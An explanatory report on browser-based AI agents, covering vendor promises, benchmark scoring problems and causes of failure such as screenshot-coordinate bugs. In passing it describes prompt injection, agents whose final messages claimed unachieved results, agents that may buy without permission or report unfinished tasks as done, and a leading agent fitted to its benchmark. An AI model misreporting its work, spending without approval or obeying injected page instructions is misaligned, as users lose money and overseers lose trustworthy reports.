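# Why web agents fall short of full autonomy, and whether people should work alongside them

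## What web agents do and what was promised of them

A web agent is an AI system that operates a web browser to carry out requests made in ordinary language. It reads pages, clicks, types and moves between sites, and people use it for jobs such as ordering groceries, filling in forms or booking a hotel. Unlike a chatbot, which replies with text, a web agent can place orders, make reservations and send emails, so its mistakes can cost money.

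Programs could already interact with some websites through an application programming interface (API), which a site's owner sets up for other software to use. But someone has to build each connection, and many sites don't offer an API. A web agent instead uses the same buttons, menus and text fields as human visitors. *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI's launch announcement for its first browser agent, presented Operator's ability to act on the web without custom integrations as an advantage.

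Operator came out on 23 January 2025, and Google and Anthropic brought browser agents to their own users over the following year. Also in January 2025, Ou, Huq and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University wrote in *CowPilot* that web agents often fail at complex tasks and at working out what the user prefers. They built a tool that lets a person and an agent share one browser.

### How a web agent works

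Suppose a person types a request for a web agent to order a 500-gram bag of ground coffee for less than $15 and have it sent to their home. A large language model, the same kind of system that writes a chatbot's answers, decides what to do on each page. The model cannot operate a browser by itself, so software called a harness shows it the page, offers it a set of actions, performs the action the model picks and limits the number of steps.

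The purchase then runs as a loop:

1. The harness opens the shop's home page. It gives the model the request, a description of the page (the observation) and a list of possible actions.
2. The model picks one action, such as typing "ground coffee" into the search box.
3. The harness performs that action in the browser, and the shop returns a page of results.
4. The harness makes a new observation and passes it to the model with a record of the actions so far.
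5. The model picks the next action: set a price filter, open a product, add it to the cart, enter the address, place the order.

The loop ends when the model picks an action that means "finished" or "failed", or when it reaches the step limit.

Ou and colleagues write the same loop as a formula. At step $t$ the website is in some state $s_t$, and the agent receives an observation $o_t$ of it. The agent's policy $\pi$, its rule for choosing what to do, produces the next action:

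$a_t = \pi(t, o_t, a_{0:t-1})$

Here $a_{0:t-1}$ stands for all the earlier actions. Performing $a_t$ changes the state to $s_{t+1}$, which gives the observation $o_{t+1}$, and so on. The objective, the user's request in their own words, stays the same throughout.

The observation is only part of the state. If the shop adds a delivery charge at checkout, the agent may not see it while comparing prices, and a $14 bag can become a $19 order several steps later. The formula also includes what the person wants only as far as the written objective expresses it, which here is one sentence about coffee. A harness can add more information, such as saved preferences or a record of past orders, and so can a person who takes over for a few steps.

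In CowPilot, the model can only click, hover, type, scroll, go to an address, switch tabs or end the run. It ends the run by reporting that the task is done, that it is done with an answer (for a request to look something up), or that it failed. The model itself decides which to report, so it can report a coffee order as done when the coffee is still in the cart, and the run will end there unless the harness or the person checks.

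Observations come in two main types. A screenshot shows the page as a person would see it, including layout, photographs and colour, but the model then has to turn "click the Add to cart button" into the right spot on the image, a step researchers call grounding. An accessibility tree is a text outline of the page's elements, which browsers produce for the screen readers that blind people use. It might list a search box, a heading and a button named "Add to cart", so the model can refer to the button directly. However, the quality of the outline depends on the page's labels, and if the site's developer never named a button, the outline may list it only as "button".

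Agents work from a page's underlying text, its visual appearance, or both. According to Ou and colleagues, early systems relied on the page's code and accessibility trees, and later ones added visual understanding. Operator worked from screenshots. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) explains that Operator's successor could choose between a visual browser and a text-based browser for simpler queries. Screen-reader labels remained useful, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) advised website owners to add them so that the company's agent would work better on their sites.

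The harness also determines where the browser runs and what the agent may do in it. Operator used its own browser on a remote computer. Google's agent in Chrome uses the browser on the user's own device while the model runs in the cloud, according to 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026), so it can reach sites where the user has already signed in. Some failures therefore have little to do with the model. When OpenAI introduced a new remote browser for ChatGPT in July 2026, it worked only on public pages. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* told users that a task would stop if a site required signing in or paying. The coffee order would have stopped at the checkout, however capable the model. On 25 August the company removed the sign-in limit by adding a sign-in form, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts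 now and stays signed in*.

### What the companies promised

At the launch of Operator, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defined agents this way: "You give them a task and they go off and do it" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Introducing Operator*). OpenAI's written announcement promised nearly the same thing and listed filling in forms and ordering groceries among the repetitive jobs Operator could do.

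Six months later, OpenAI claimed more for ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025. It said the agent would handle "complex tasks from start to finish", and one of its sample requests was to plan and buy the ingredients of a Japanese breakfast for four. On 21 October it released Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in. OpenAI wrote that a user planning a dinner party could give Atlas a recipe and ask it to find a grocery store, fill a cart and order everything to the house. The company called Atlas a step towards a future in which most use of the web happens through agents.

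In September 2025, Google said that its Gemini model would soon act on web pages for Chrome users (9to5Google, 2025). The feature, called auto browse, arrived on 28 January 2026 for paying subscribers in the United States. Google's *The new era of browsing* promises an experience that "handles multi-step chores on your behalf". In its most ambitious example, auto browse would identify the decorations in a photograph of a party, search for similar ones and put them in the cart, while keeping to a budget and applying discount codes.

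Anthropic promised the least. In August 2025, it gave 1,000 testers a Chrome extension called Claude for Chrome, later renamed Claude in Chrome. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) argued that being able to see pages, click buttons and fill in forms would make Anthropic's model "substantially more useful". The company reported improvements in its own office work, such as scheduling meetings, drafting email replies and handling routine expense reports. Much of the announcement dealt with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page or an email so that the agent obeys them instead of its user.

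OpenAI and Google promised agents that would do the work and also know the user. Operator let people save standing instructions, such as their preferred airlines on a booking site. Atlas could remember details from the sites a person visited, and OpenAI spoke of an assistant "that understands your world". One picture in the Atlas announcement shows a user asking for "the usual beach-day stuff", a request that depends on knowing the user's habits. Google said a coming feature, Personal Intelligence, would turn Chrome into "a trusted partner that understands you".

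In the same announcements, the companies left much of the work to the user. OpenAI designed Operator so that a user ordering the coffee would take over the browser to log in, enter payment details and solve any CAPTCHA (a puzzle that sites use to keep automated visitors out), then approve the order before Operator submitted it. ChatGPT agent, auto browse and the Claude pilot also asked before a purchase. The companies gave safety and control as their reasons for these pauses. Even a competent agent might have to wait for its owner's consent before spending money, so the pauses do not show that the agents were unable to place an order.

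Since then the companies have automated some of these checks. In August 2026 Claude in Chrome began to act without approval for each action. A second AI system, a classifier, now compares what the agent is about to do with what the user asked for and blocks a mismatch, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Users can switch this off and approve actions themselves. OpenAI still involves the user in payments. Its late-2026 Wallet feature requires the user to review the merchant, the items and the total, and then to authorise the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, according to its release notes.

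The companies also admitted to weaknesses in their agents. OpenAI said that Operator had trouble with complex interfaces such as calendars and slideshow editors, and that Atlas's agent mode might make mistakes on complex workflows. In its user instructions, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Google warns that the agent may click the wrong button, put the wrong quantity in the cart, buy something without permission or report a task as done when it is not. Google says users are responsible for what the agent does, including unexpected purchases, and calls monitoring the most important protection. These admissions put the companies closer to the Carnegie Mellon researchers than their headlines suggested.

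Most of the 2025 products no longer exist under their original names. OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent too. The old help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, now directs users to ChatGPT Work and its cloud browser. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to close on 9 August 2026, and its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. Google closed Project Mariner, an earlier experimental agent, on 4 May 2026 and moved the technology into other products, according to APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026). Auto browse was still available in August 2026, and Claude in Chrome had expanded to every paid Claude plan by then.

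The closures did not prove that web agents had failed. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) described the end of Atlas as more of a reshuffle than a retreat from browsing, and the successor products fit that description.

### The claim under test

The opposing view takes up the first two sentences of the CowPilot paper. Agents, Ou and colleagues wrote, often "fall short on complex tasks in real-world contexts and modeling user preference", and this gives people an opportunity to collaborate with them. The passage contains three separate statements:

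- Web agents often fail at complex tasks on real websites.
- Web agents often fail at preference modelling, which means forming and using an estimate of what a particular user wants.
- People should therefore collaborate with web agents.

The paper describes working alongside web agents only as an opportunity. Saying that people should do so is a stronger claim, but it is the one that matters to somebody deciding whether to hand over a task and leave the agent unsupervised.

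A web agent can fail because it cannot complete a complex task or because it does not model the user's preferences. In the coffee order, an agent that adds a one-kilogram bag to the cart, or cannot get past the address form, has failed to carry out a clear request. Another agent might make every click correctly and get a 500-gram bag delivered for $13, but the coffee is caffeinated and ground for espresso, and the buyer drinks decaf from a French press. That agent met every condition in the request but did not know the buyer's full goal, which the buyer had never stated.

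Both runs end with the wrong coffee, so telling which failure occurred requires checking what information the agent had. Google makes nearly the same distinction when it warns that Gemini might misunderstand what the user wants or the website itself. An agent that guesses wrong about whether "less than $15" includes delivery has arguably made both mistakes.

When an agent can't carry out a known goal, a better model or harness can in principle fix the problem without the user's help. Judging by the reports of one sceptical user, Willison, execution has already improved since 2025. In October he compared Atlas's agent mode to a beginner learning to use a mouse, and in December he reported that Claude in Chrome had found a forgotten setting in a confusing control panel in under two minutes. But even an agent that is skilled with websites has to get preferences, such as drinking decaf, from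 the user, whether through an answer to a question, a record of earlier orders or a correction along the way.

For the same reason, the advice to collaborate does not follow directly from the two failures. One question before the agent starts might be enough to solve the decaf problem, and the buyer could then leave the agent alone. A stuck address form needs someone who is present at the right moment, notices the trouble and can fix it. If the buyer has to watch the whole run to catch that moment, ordering the coffee by hand may be quicker.

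In autonomous mode, the agent works from request to finish without human action. In collaborative mode, the person and the agent can both act during the same task and pass control back and forth. Each stretch in which the person takes over is called an intervention. The commercial products fall between these two modes. They work alone by default, but they stop for approval at certain steps and let the user take over the browser at any time. Auto browse, for example, has one button for taking over a task and another for giving it back. Approving the coffee order involves the buyer less than collaboration would, because the buyer only accepts or refuses a step the agent has chosen. Correcting the address in the form and then handing the browser back is an intervention.

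## Why success rates differ so much between tests

In late 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98% on a test of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint (Artificial Analysis, *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved*, 2026). It scored 62.3% on 300 tasks across 20 web applications in *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026).

Part of the gap comes from how the tests are scored. The office test gives partial credit, so a spreadsheet with one wrong cell can still earn most of its marks. Kerboua and colleagues report a success rate, the share of tasks the agent completed in full, so one missed requirement fails the whole task. They also calculated a score with partial credit, and Opus 5.5 reached 73.5% on it, which closes about 11 of the 36 points.

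The other 25 points come from the tests themselves. Scores depend on which tasks the researchers pick, whether the agent works on live websites or on copies, and whether it has to look something up or change something. They also depend on the number of steps allowed, the harness and the judge. In 2025, differences like these accounted for the gap between a reported success rate of nearly 90% and a measured rate of 30%.

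### Inflated scores on WebVoyager

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, to compare agents. When OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025, a popular benchmark was WebVoyager, a live test in which agents work on 15 real public websites. OpenAI and Browser Use, a company that makes software for web agents, had both reported success rates close to 90% on it. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether agents were really that good.

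Many of WebVoyager's tasks are easy. WebVoyager adapted some from an older collection and used a language model to generate more. Xue and colleagues built a deliberately simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened a result and checked whether the answer was there. It could not set a filter or fill in a form, yet it solved 51 of 100 sampled tasks. This method works only for looking things up, so the agent would fail any state-changing task, one that ends by altering something on a site, such as adding a bag of coffee to a cart.

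The grading was also too generous. WebVoyager used a model judge, a language model that decides from the record of a run whether the agent completed the task. The judge considered the agent's closing message, which sometimes claimed results the agent had not achieved. When Xue and colleagues ran the judge on GPT-4o, it agreed with human graders on only 73.9% of runs.

### Online-Mind2Web, then and now

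Xue and colleagues built a live test, Online-Mind2Web, to replace WebVoyager. They started from Mind2Web, an older set of tasks that crowd workers had written for real websites. Of 650 tasks they sampled, 47% no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions. They kept 167 Mind2Web tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from a related benchmark and wrote 75 new ones, for a total of 300 tasks on 136 popular sites. A task counts as easy if a person needs at most five steps, medium at six to ten and hard at eleven or more. The search-only agent solved 22% of a 100-task sample and about 3% of the hard tasks in it.

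The researchers dropped ambiguous requests and sites with strong protection against bots. Both choices make the test a cleaner measure of navigation, but real users meet these obstacles, and even an agent with a perfect score would be untested on them.

At least two people then graded every run of six agents, and a third settled disagreements. Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four scored between 28.0% and 30.7%. Browser Use's agent, one of those with a reported score near 90% on WebVoyager, got 30.0%. SeeAct, a simple research agent from early 2024, slightly outscored it and two other newer agents. The average success rate fell as tasks got longer, by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard.

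The companies did not necessarily invent their figures, since the tasks were different and Xue and colleagues told the agents not to use Google Search. But a customer who took 90% as the chance that an agent would finish an errand would have been badly misled.

Online-Mind2Web scores have since risen past WebVoyager's earlier scores. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a public leaderboard, lists Browser Use's cloud agent at 97.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 93.0%. It notes that the two companies used different judges, so the scores are not directly comparable. The choice of judge could account for several points. The agents ABP (running Claude Opus 4.6) and TinyFish have 90.53% and 90.0% on Steel.dev's list, but got 86% and 81% in a March 2026 comparison that Browser Use ran with its own judge.

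Browser Use graded its competitors there and put its own product 11 points ahead of the next one. The developers of ABP and TinyFish have published all 300 of their runs, so outsiders can check them. Even the lower figures are at least about 20 points above the score human graders gave Operator in 2025, so agents have very probably improved a lot on this kind of task. It is much less certain whether the best agent now succeeds 90% or 97% of the time.

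### From WebArena to WebArena-Pro

Live sites change between runs, and researchers cannot keep placing real orders on them, so some tests are self-hosted, meaning they run on copies of websites that the researchers control and can reset. The best known, WebArena, has 812 tasks on six sites, including a shop, a forum and a map. People complete about 78% of the tasks. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), the best reported success rate for agents rose from about 14% when WebArena was introduced to 61.7% some eighteen months later.

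Some of that rise came from fitting agents to the test. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) found that STeP, then the leading agent, contained hand-written routines for WebArena's tasks, such as opening a user's profile on the forum. WebArena had no hidden tasks that would have exposed this. *Surfer 2* (2025) used a milder form of tailoring, giving its agent a short set of extra instructions for each category of task.

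A later release, WebArena-Verified, keeps the setting but fixes the grading. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), the benchmark's makers audited the tasks and reference answers and replaced the old checks with deterministic code, which always gives the same verdict on the same run. Even so, researchers do not always run the same set of tasks. *Web$hell* (2026) covers only 789 of the 812 tasks because the other 23 need a copy of Wikipedia that the researchers could not download. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) ranks its own NorthCUA-Pro first among open-source models on WebArena-Verified, ahead of the larger Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3.

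WebArena-Pro, published in November 2026, is a much broader self-hosted test. Its 20 applications imitate services such as Notion, Slack, Spotify, Figma and Airbnb, and the software resets them before every task. Of the 300 tasks, 204 stay within one application and 96 involve two or more. In one task, the agent must create a Notion page that summarises a support ticket about dropped connections and names the person responsible for it. Audio or video is needed for 79 of the 300 tasks, including some that stay within one application. An agent may take up to 50 browser actions per task.

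OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first place at 62.3%. Kimi 3.1 Pro followed at 60.7% and Qwen 3.8 Max Prime at 55.7%. With 300 tasks, chance alone gives a standard error of

$\sqrt{0.623 \times 0.377 / 300} \approx 0.028$

or 2.8 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so the test cannot reliably separate the first three models.

Audio and video explain little of the shortfall. The two leading models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5, each completed only 64.3% of the 221 tasks without them. Working across applications lowered success rates more. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 67.2% of single-site tasks but 52.1% of tasks involving more than one site, while Opus 5.5 completed 65.7% and 55.2%. Results also varied by type of task. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 81.8% of communication tasks, such as sending messages, but 57.7% of travel tasks, which was still the best travel score.

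Many failures were near misses. Across the five strongest combinations of model and harness, 59.2% of failed runs earned partial credit. In one failed run, Kimi gathered the details for a sales order from two applications and filled in the order in a third, but ran out of steps with the page still marked "Not Saved". Such a run gets most of the credit under partial scoring, even though the business would have no order.

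The researchers also made the test hard on purpose by running a language-model agent on each candidate task and discarding those it solved on the first attempt. In the same harness, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 71.0% of a separate development set of 100 easier tasks, but 25.3% of the main ones. The 62.3% is therefore useful for comparing agents, but a poor estimate of how often an agent would fail at an ordinary request.

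### One model in several harnesses

An agent's score depends on its harness as well as its model. Kerboua and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 30.3% of the WebArena-Pro tasks in GenericAgent, a basic research harness that prompts the model for one action at a time, and 48.0% in OpenCode, a harness built for programming work.

Gemini received sound and video directly in GenericAgent, but worked from transcripts and still frames in OpenCode. When the researchers gave GenericAgent transcripts and frames as well, the score was 29.3%. On tasks with no audio or video, Gemini scored 26.2% in GenericAgent and 47.5% in OpenCode, so the difference in media tools cannot be the main reason for the gap.

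OpenCode also let the model run commands and handle files outside the browser, and Gemini did so more than a thousand times over the 300 tasks. The leading models had similar help, since GPT-6.1 Sol ran in Codex and Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code. These are their companies' own programming harnesses, which the researchers connected to a browser. Kerboua and colleagues warn that their results compare combinations of model and harness, so differences should not be credited to either alone.

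No harness is best for every model. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs agents independently of their makers, tested 12 models on Online-Mind2Web in two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser Use. The project's *Online Mind2Web* page lists GPT-5 at 42.3% in SeeAct and 32.0% in Browser Use, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 28.3% in SeeAct and 38.3% in Browser Use. A company that compared these two models in only one harness would therefore have picked the weaker one for the other harness.

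*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), the largest harness comparison, ran 19 models in up to five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. The agents worked mainly through a command line, tools and APIs rather than web pages. Across the 18 models that ran in all five harnesses, the median spread was 47.9 points between models and 8.3 between harnesses. Among the five best models, it was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses. The choice of model therefore matters more when the options range from weak to strong, but among the best models the harness matters about as much.

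Step limits also affect some combinations far more than others. In GenericAgent, 52.2% of failed WebArena-Pro runs hit the 50-step limit. For Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, only about four of 113 failures (3.5%) did, so letting those runs continue could have raised its score by little more than one point. Extra steps do not always help a weaker set-up either. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed 58 of 165 tasks with a 15-step limit and 57 with a 25-step limit. Some tests limit time instead. Browser Use reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 passed 80 of 100 tasks on the company's own benchmark, and that four of the 20 failures came from a 30-minute limit.

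### Who decides whether a task succeeded

Human graders are slow and expensive, so most tests rely on code or a model judge. Code can check whether an order exists in a shop's database, or whether an answer matches the expected text. It is consistent, but often too strict. Gan and colleagues used a 165-task version of WebArena and reviewed the runs that its checker had marked as failures. In the best of four settings, their review raised the number of successful tasks from 51 to 63. Some of the rejected answers were correct but in the wrong format. Across the four settings, the checker had understated the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points.

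*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) similarly found that the failing verdict was wrong in 15.3% of 150 failed runs from five benchmarks. In most of these cases the checker rejected good work, and in the rest the task itself was broken. Both audits looked only at failed runs, so they could not catch bad runs that had passed, and their corrections can only raise scores.

Model judges can accept an unexpected but valid solution, which makes them useful on live sites where no fixed answer lasts. Xue and colleagues designed one called WebJudge, which works in three stages:

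1. A model reads the request and lists its key requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
2. It rates each screenshot from the run for relevance and keeps the important ones.
3. It compares the requirements with the chosen screenshots and the list of actions, then declares success or failure.

WebJudge ignores the agent's final message, which had misled the WebVoyager judge. When WebJudge ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, its verdicts matched human verdicts on 85.7% of runs.

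High agreement with human graders does not guarantee an accurate score, because a judge's errors may be mostly in the same direction. Human graders gave Operator a success rate of 61.3%. For the same recorded runs, WebJudge gave it 71.8% when using GPT-4o and 58.3% when using o4-mini. The problem grows as agents improve, because a judge that is wrong about one run in seven can't reliably distinguish an agent that succeeds 93% of the time from one that succeeds 97% of the time.

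WebArena-Pro combines the two methods. Each task has a rubric that lists separate requirements, and the agent must meet all of them to succeed. If a requirement has a single clear answer, it is checked only by code. For the others, the system runs a code check first, then looks for patterns in the agent's actions, and finally uses a model judge, stopping as soon as one of these checks passes. Fewer good runs fail on a technicality this way, but a bad run gets several chances to pass.

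The judge, Qwen 3.6 27B, agreed with people on 89.5% of individual requirements. Two more expensive candidates scored only slightly higher, at 90.5% and 90.6%. Agreement on whole tasks may be lower, because one wrong verdict on a requirement can turn a success into a failure.

The choice of rubric can affect a success rate more than errors in applying it. One ShellBench task asks the agent to choose a restaurant and name the files that determined the budget and timing. Agents picked the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts (98%), but only 220 attempts (26%) met all nine requirements, and 518 failed only because they did not name the right files. Nearly all the attempts would have satisfied a user who only wanted a place to eat, but they might not have satisfied an accountant who had to justify the expense.

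### Current scores

The table gives the best results for different kinds of tests. The July figures come from an index by Steel.dev and include two tests on which agents still do poorly: HealthAdminBench, which covers health-care administration, and ClawBench, which uses live websites.

| Test | Date | Tasks | Harness and model | Best score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office test | December 2026 | 52 document-editing tasks, with partial credit | Browser tools and screenshots; Opus 5.5 and two OpenAI models | 98% | Artificial Analysis |
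| Online-Mind2Web | March 2026 | 300 everyday tasks on 136 live sites | Browser Use Cloud | 97.0%, by the developer's own judge | Steel.dev |
| WebArena-Pro | November 2026 | 300 lookup and state-changing tasks on 20 self-hosted applications | Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol; Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 62.3% | Kerboua and colleagues |
| WebArena-Verified | November 2026 | 812 lookup and state-changing tasks on self-hosted sites | NorthCUA Harness with NorthCUA-Pro | First among open-source models | *NorthCUA Technical Report* |
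| HealthAdminBench | July 2026 | Health-care administration | Browser Use with Claude Mythos 5 | 51.9% | Steel.dev |
| ClawBench | July 2026 | 153 everyday tasks on 144 live sites | Claude Sonnet 4.6; harness not listed | 33.3% | Steel.dev |
| ShellBench (wider than browsing) | December 2026 | 100 everyday tasks through a command line, tools and APIs | GPT-6 Astra, average of five harnesses | 62.5% | Koc and colleagues |

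The rows do not rank the tests by difficulty, because almost everything differs between them. Opus 5.5, which did very well on the office test, averaged only 47.0% on ShellBench.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A success rate is an average, so very different agents can have the same rate. Koc and colleagues give each agent three attempts at each task and define three measures. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed, Pass@3 is the share of tasks on which at least one of the three attempts succeeds, and Pass³ is the share of tasks on which all three succeed.

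Suppose that two agents each try the same ten errands three times, and that both have a Pass@1 of 60%. The first always completes the same six errands and always fails the other four. Its Pass@3 and Pass³ are also 60%. The second has a 60% chance on every attempt at every errand. Its expected results are:

- Pass@3: $1 - 0.4^3 = 0.936$, or 93.6%
- Pass³: $0.6^3 = 0.216$, or 21.6%

The first agent's owner soon learns which errands to hand over and doesn't have to check them, while the second agent's owner has to check every errand every time, even one that went well last week. Most people would rather own the first agent, but the second would look much better if a company advertised Pass@3.

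Real agents seem to fall somewhere between the two. Artificial Analysis repeated its office tasks and found that, for four models, 29% to 54% of the lost points were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt. The other 46% to 71% were on items that the model got right at least once, although the firm concluded that retrying does not help much. Opus 5.5 was far steadier, losing points on only two of the 52 tasks.

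There is less evidence from harder browser tests. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* project lists one run for each of its 22 Online-Mind2Web results, and it has paused adding new models to focus on measuring reliability. Gan and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite with and without written guidance for many of the tasks. At 25 steps, 20 tasks went from failure to success with guidance and 14 went from success to failure, a net gain of only six. The guidance may have caused some of these changes and chance others, but one run per setting is not enough to tell which.

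Kerboua and colleagues say repeated runs would strengthen their conclusions about reliability. The 300 WebArena-Pro tasks cost $386 in model fees with Opus 5.5, so running them three times would cost about $1,160, a small expense for a company that wants customers to leave its agent unsupervised.

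## Reading the page, acting on it and reporting the result

To put a bag of coffee in a cart, an agent has to read the page, choose an action, carry it out in the right spot and check the result. A mistake at any of these stages can look like poor judgement to an observer, but the right fix depends on the cause. A bad choice may call for a better model, while a misplaced click may need only a small repair to the harness.

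### Reading the page

*The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 175 jobs in a simulated software firm. Many of the jobs used ownCloud, a web program for storing and editing files, which showed a welcome window that a person would close by clicking an "x". OpenHands, an agent that read pages as text, got stuck because it didn't click the "x". OWL RolePlay, which looked at pages visually, had less trouble with the window but clicked the wrong elements more often than OpenHands did.

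Pop-ups still lower agents' success rates. In *LOWAGENT*, Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on six websites with and without a cookie notice and an advertisement for an app. Agents did worse when they had to close both to reach the page they needed. None of the models tested was among the strongest of late 2026, so the best agents may handle pop-ups better.

One study tested agents on the same websites in five languages, with identical code and equivalent tasks. GPT-6 Luna completed 83.6% of the tasks in English but 14.7 percentage points fewer in Amharic. The open model GPT-OSS-20B dropped by 33.3 points, from 64.2%. In one Bengali run, the agent searched for the right product but skipped the price filter and chose an item that broke the price limit. The requests were in the same language as the pages, so the agents may have done worse partly because they misunderstood the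 requests.

Some information never reaches the model. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that works from screenshots of live websites. Some charts showed their values only while the pointer rested on them, and the agent could not hover at first. After Han added that action and fixed a separate clicking fault, the agent solved four of five such tasks, up from none. An agent that reads the page's text instead of a screenshot can also miss information. Some sites stored numbers as unusual characters that only the site's own font displayed as digits, so the right figure was visible on the screen but not in the text.

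### Finding the right item

After reading the page, the model decides where to go next. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, June 2026) separates finding the right item from carrying out the action on it. The researchers built ten websites, including a mail program and a housing site, and created 1,800 tasks with one correct target each. Software behind each site recorded events such as opening a product page or sending a message, so the researchers could trace every run automatically.

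An agent counted as having found the target if the target was the last item it opened before its final action. The share of tasks in which the agent found the target, multiplied by the share of those tasks it then completed, gives roughly the overall success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that is $0.910 \times 0.937 \approx 0.853$.

| Agent | Found the target | Completed the task after finding it | Overall success |
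|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 93.7% | 85.3% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | 89.4% | 92.4% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 66.3% | 86.7% | 58.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 49.2% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Fara-7B | 47.3% | 75.0% | 35.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 43.3% | 78.6% | 34.4% |

All six agents failed more often at finding the target than at finishing the task once they had found it. Claude failed to find the target in about 9 of every 100 runs, and found it but then failed in about 6. For UI-TARS, the figures were about 51 and 13. A developer could not tell from overall success rates alone which skill to train, because the three small agents had nearly the same rate even though GUI-Owl was the worst of them at finding the target and the best at finishing afterwards.

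Chung and colleagues made the search harder by adding look-alikes that matched the target's title, price and category but differed in a detail shown only on the item's own page. For example, a coffee shop might list two bags that look identical in the search results, though one is ground and the other whole-bean. As the number of look-alikes rose from one to three, the Claude and OpenAI agents kept roughly 90% of their success at finding the target, while the other four agents lost between 26% and 49% of theirs.

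The researchers also compared failed runs with successful ones that had reached the same point. When a failed run took a wrong turn, the first mistake was most often opening the wrong item's page. Other runs failed because the agent acted too soon, usually without opening an item or looking at the alternatives. The smaller agents sometimes acted before doing a search that the task required, which the Claude and OpenAI agents rarely did.

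These websites behave more predictably than real ones. They have no delayed loading or personalised content, and the requests follow templates that leave little ambiguity. Carrying out actions may therefore cause a larger share of failures on the open web, where buttons and menus behave less predictably.

### Turning a decision into a click

Han's evidence comes from WebRetriever, a benchmark with 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites. In the version Han worked on, the agent starts at a given address, uses the site's own menus and filters, and returns one answer that graders can check exactly. WebRetriever's developers found that reaching the right page was not enough to predict whether an agent would complete the task. On the leaderboard Han cites, Anthropic's computer-use agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest success rate, at 47%. An agent running Kimi K3 had 28%, and SeeAct, an older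 research agent running GPT-4o, had 6%.

Han entered a contest based on this benchmark and used Claude Opus 4.6 throughout. In the first full practice run, none of the agent's 1,312 clicks landed in the right or bottom quarter of the screen.

The page measured 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, but the service that ran the model shrank each screenshot to about 1,440 by 810 before the model saw it. The model gave the position of a button on the small image, and the harness clicked at that position on the full-size page. A button at $(x, y)$ therefore got a click at

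$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}x, \tfrac{3}{4}y\right)$

so the miss grew with the button's distance from the top left corner. On a film database, the model chose the option "Movie" at (287, 400) on the small image. The harness clicked at (285, 396) on the page, but the option was near (379, 528), about 160 pixels away. The model had chosen correctly and pointed accurately, yet anyone watching would have seen an agent clicking on the wrong thing.

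The fault came from starter code, written for another model, that the organisers gave every team. Han changed the harness so that it shrank the screenshots itself and multiplied the model's coordinates by 4/3. On a real page, the agent then clicked within 5 pixels of three targets it had previously missed by 122 to 189 pixels. On 24 practice tasks, successes rose from 8 to 20. Other changes went in at the same time, but the share of tasks that ran out of steps fell from 67% to 4%, which fits Han's view that misplaced clicks had kept the agent stuck in loops.

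Correct coordinates did not fix every control. Han found several other ways for a sound decision to fail:

- The browser drew some dropdown menus outside the page, so the open menu never appeared in the screenshot. In one task, the agent clicked the same menu nine times and gave up.
- Some date boxes accept a date only in a fixed year-month-day format, so Han's harness converts whatever the model writes. Calendars had also given Operator trouble.
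- Typed text goes to whichever box is active. If the click before it misses slightly, the text ends up in another box or nowhere.
- The instructions told the model how to press Enter after typing, but the harness never pressed it. This affected 79 of 356 typing actions.
- Charts and documents embedded from other sites sometimes ignored ordinary clicks.

The model caused some of the trouble itself. In 15 of 305 practice runs, it added stray formatting markers to its replies. The harness typed these markers into search boxes, and the searches returned nothing. Han could score 13 of these runs, and 12 of them failed.

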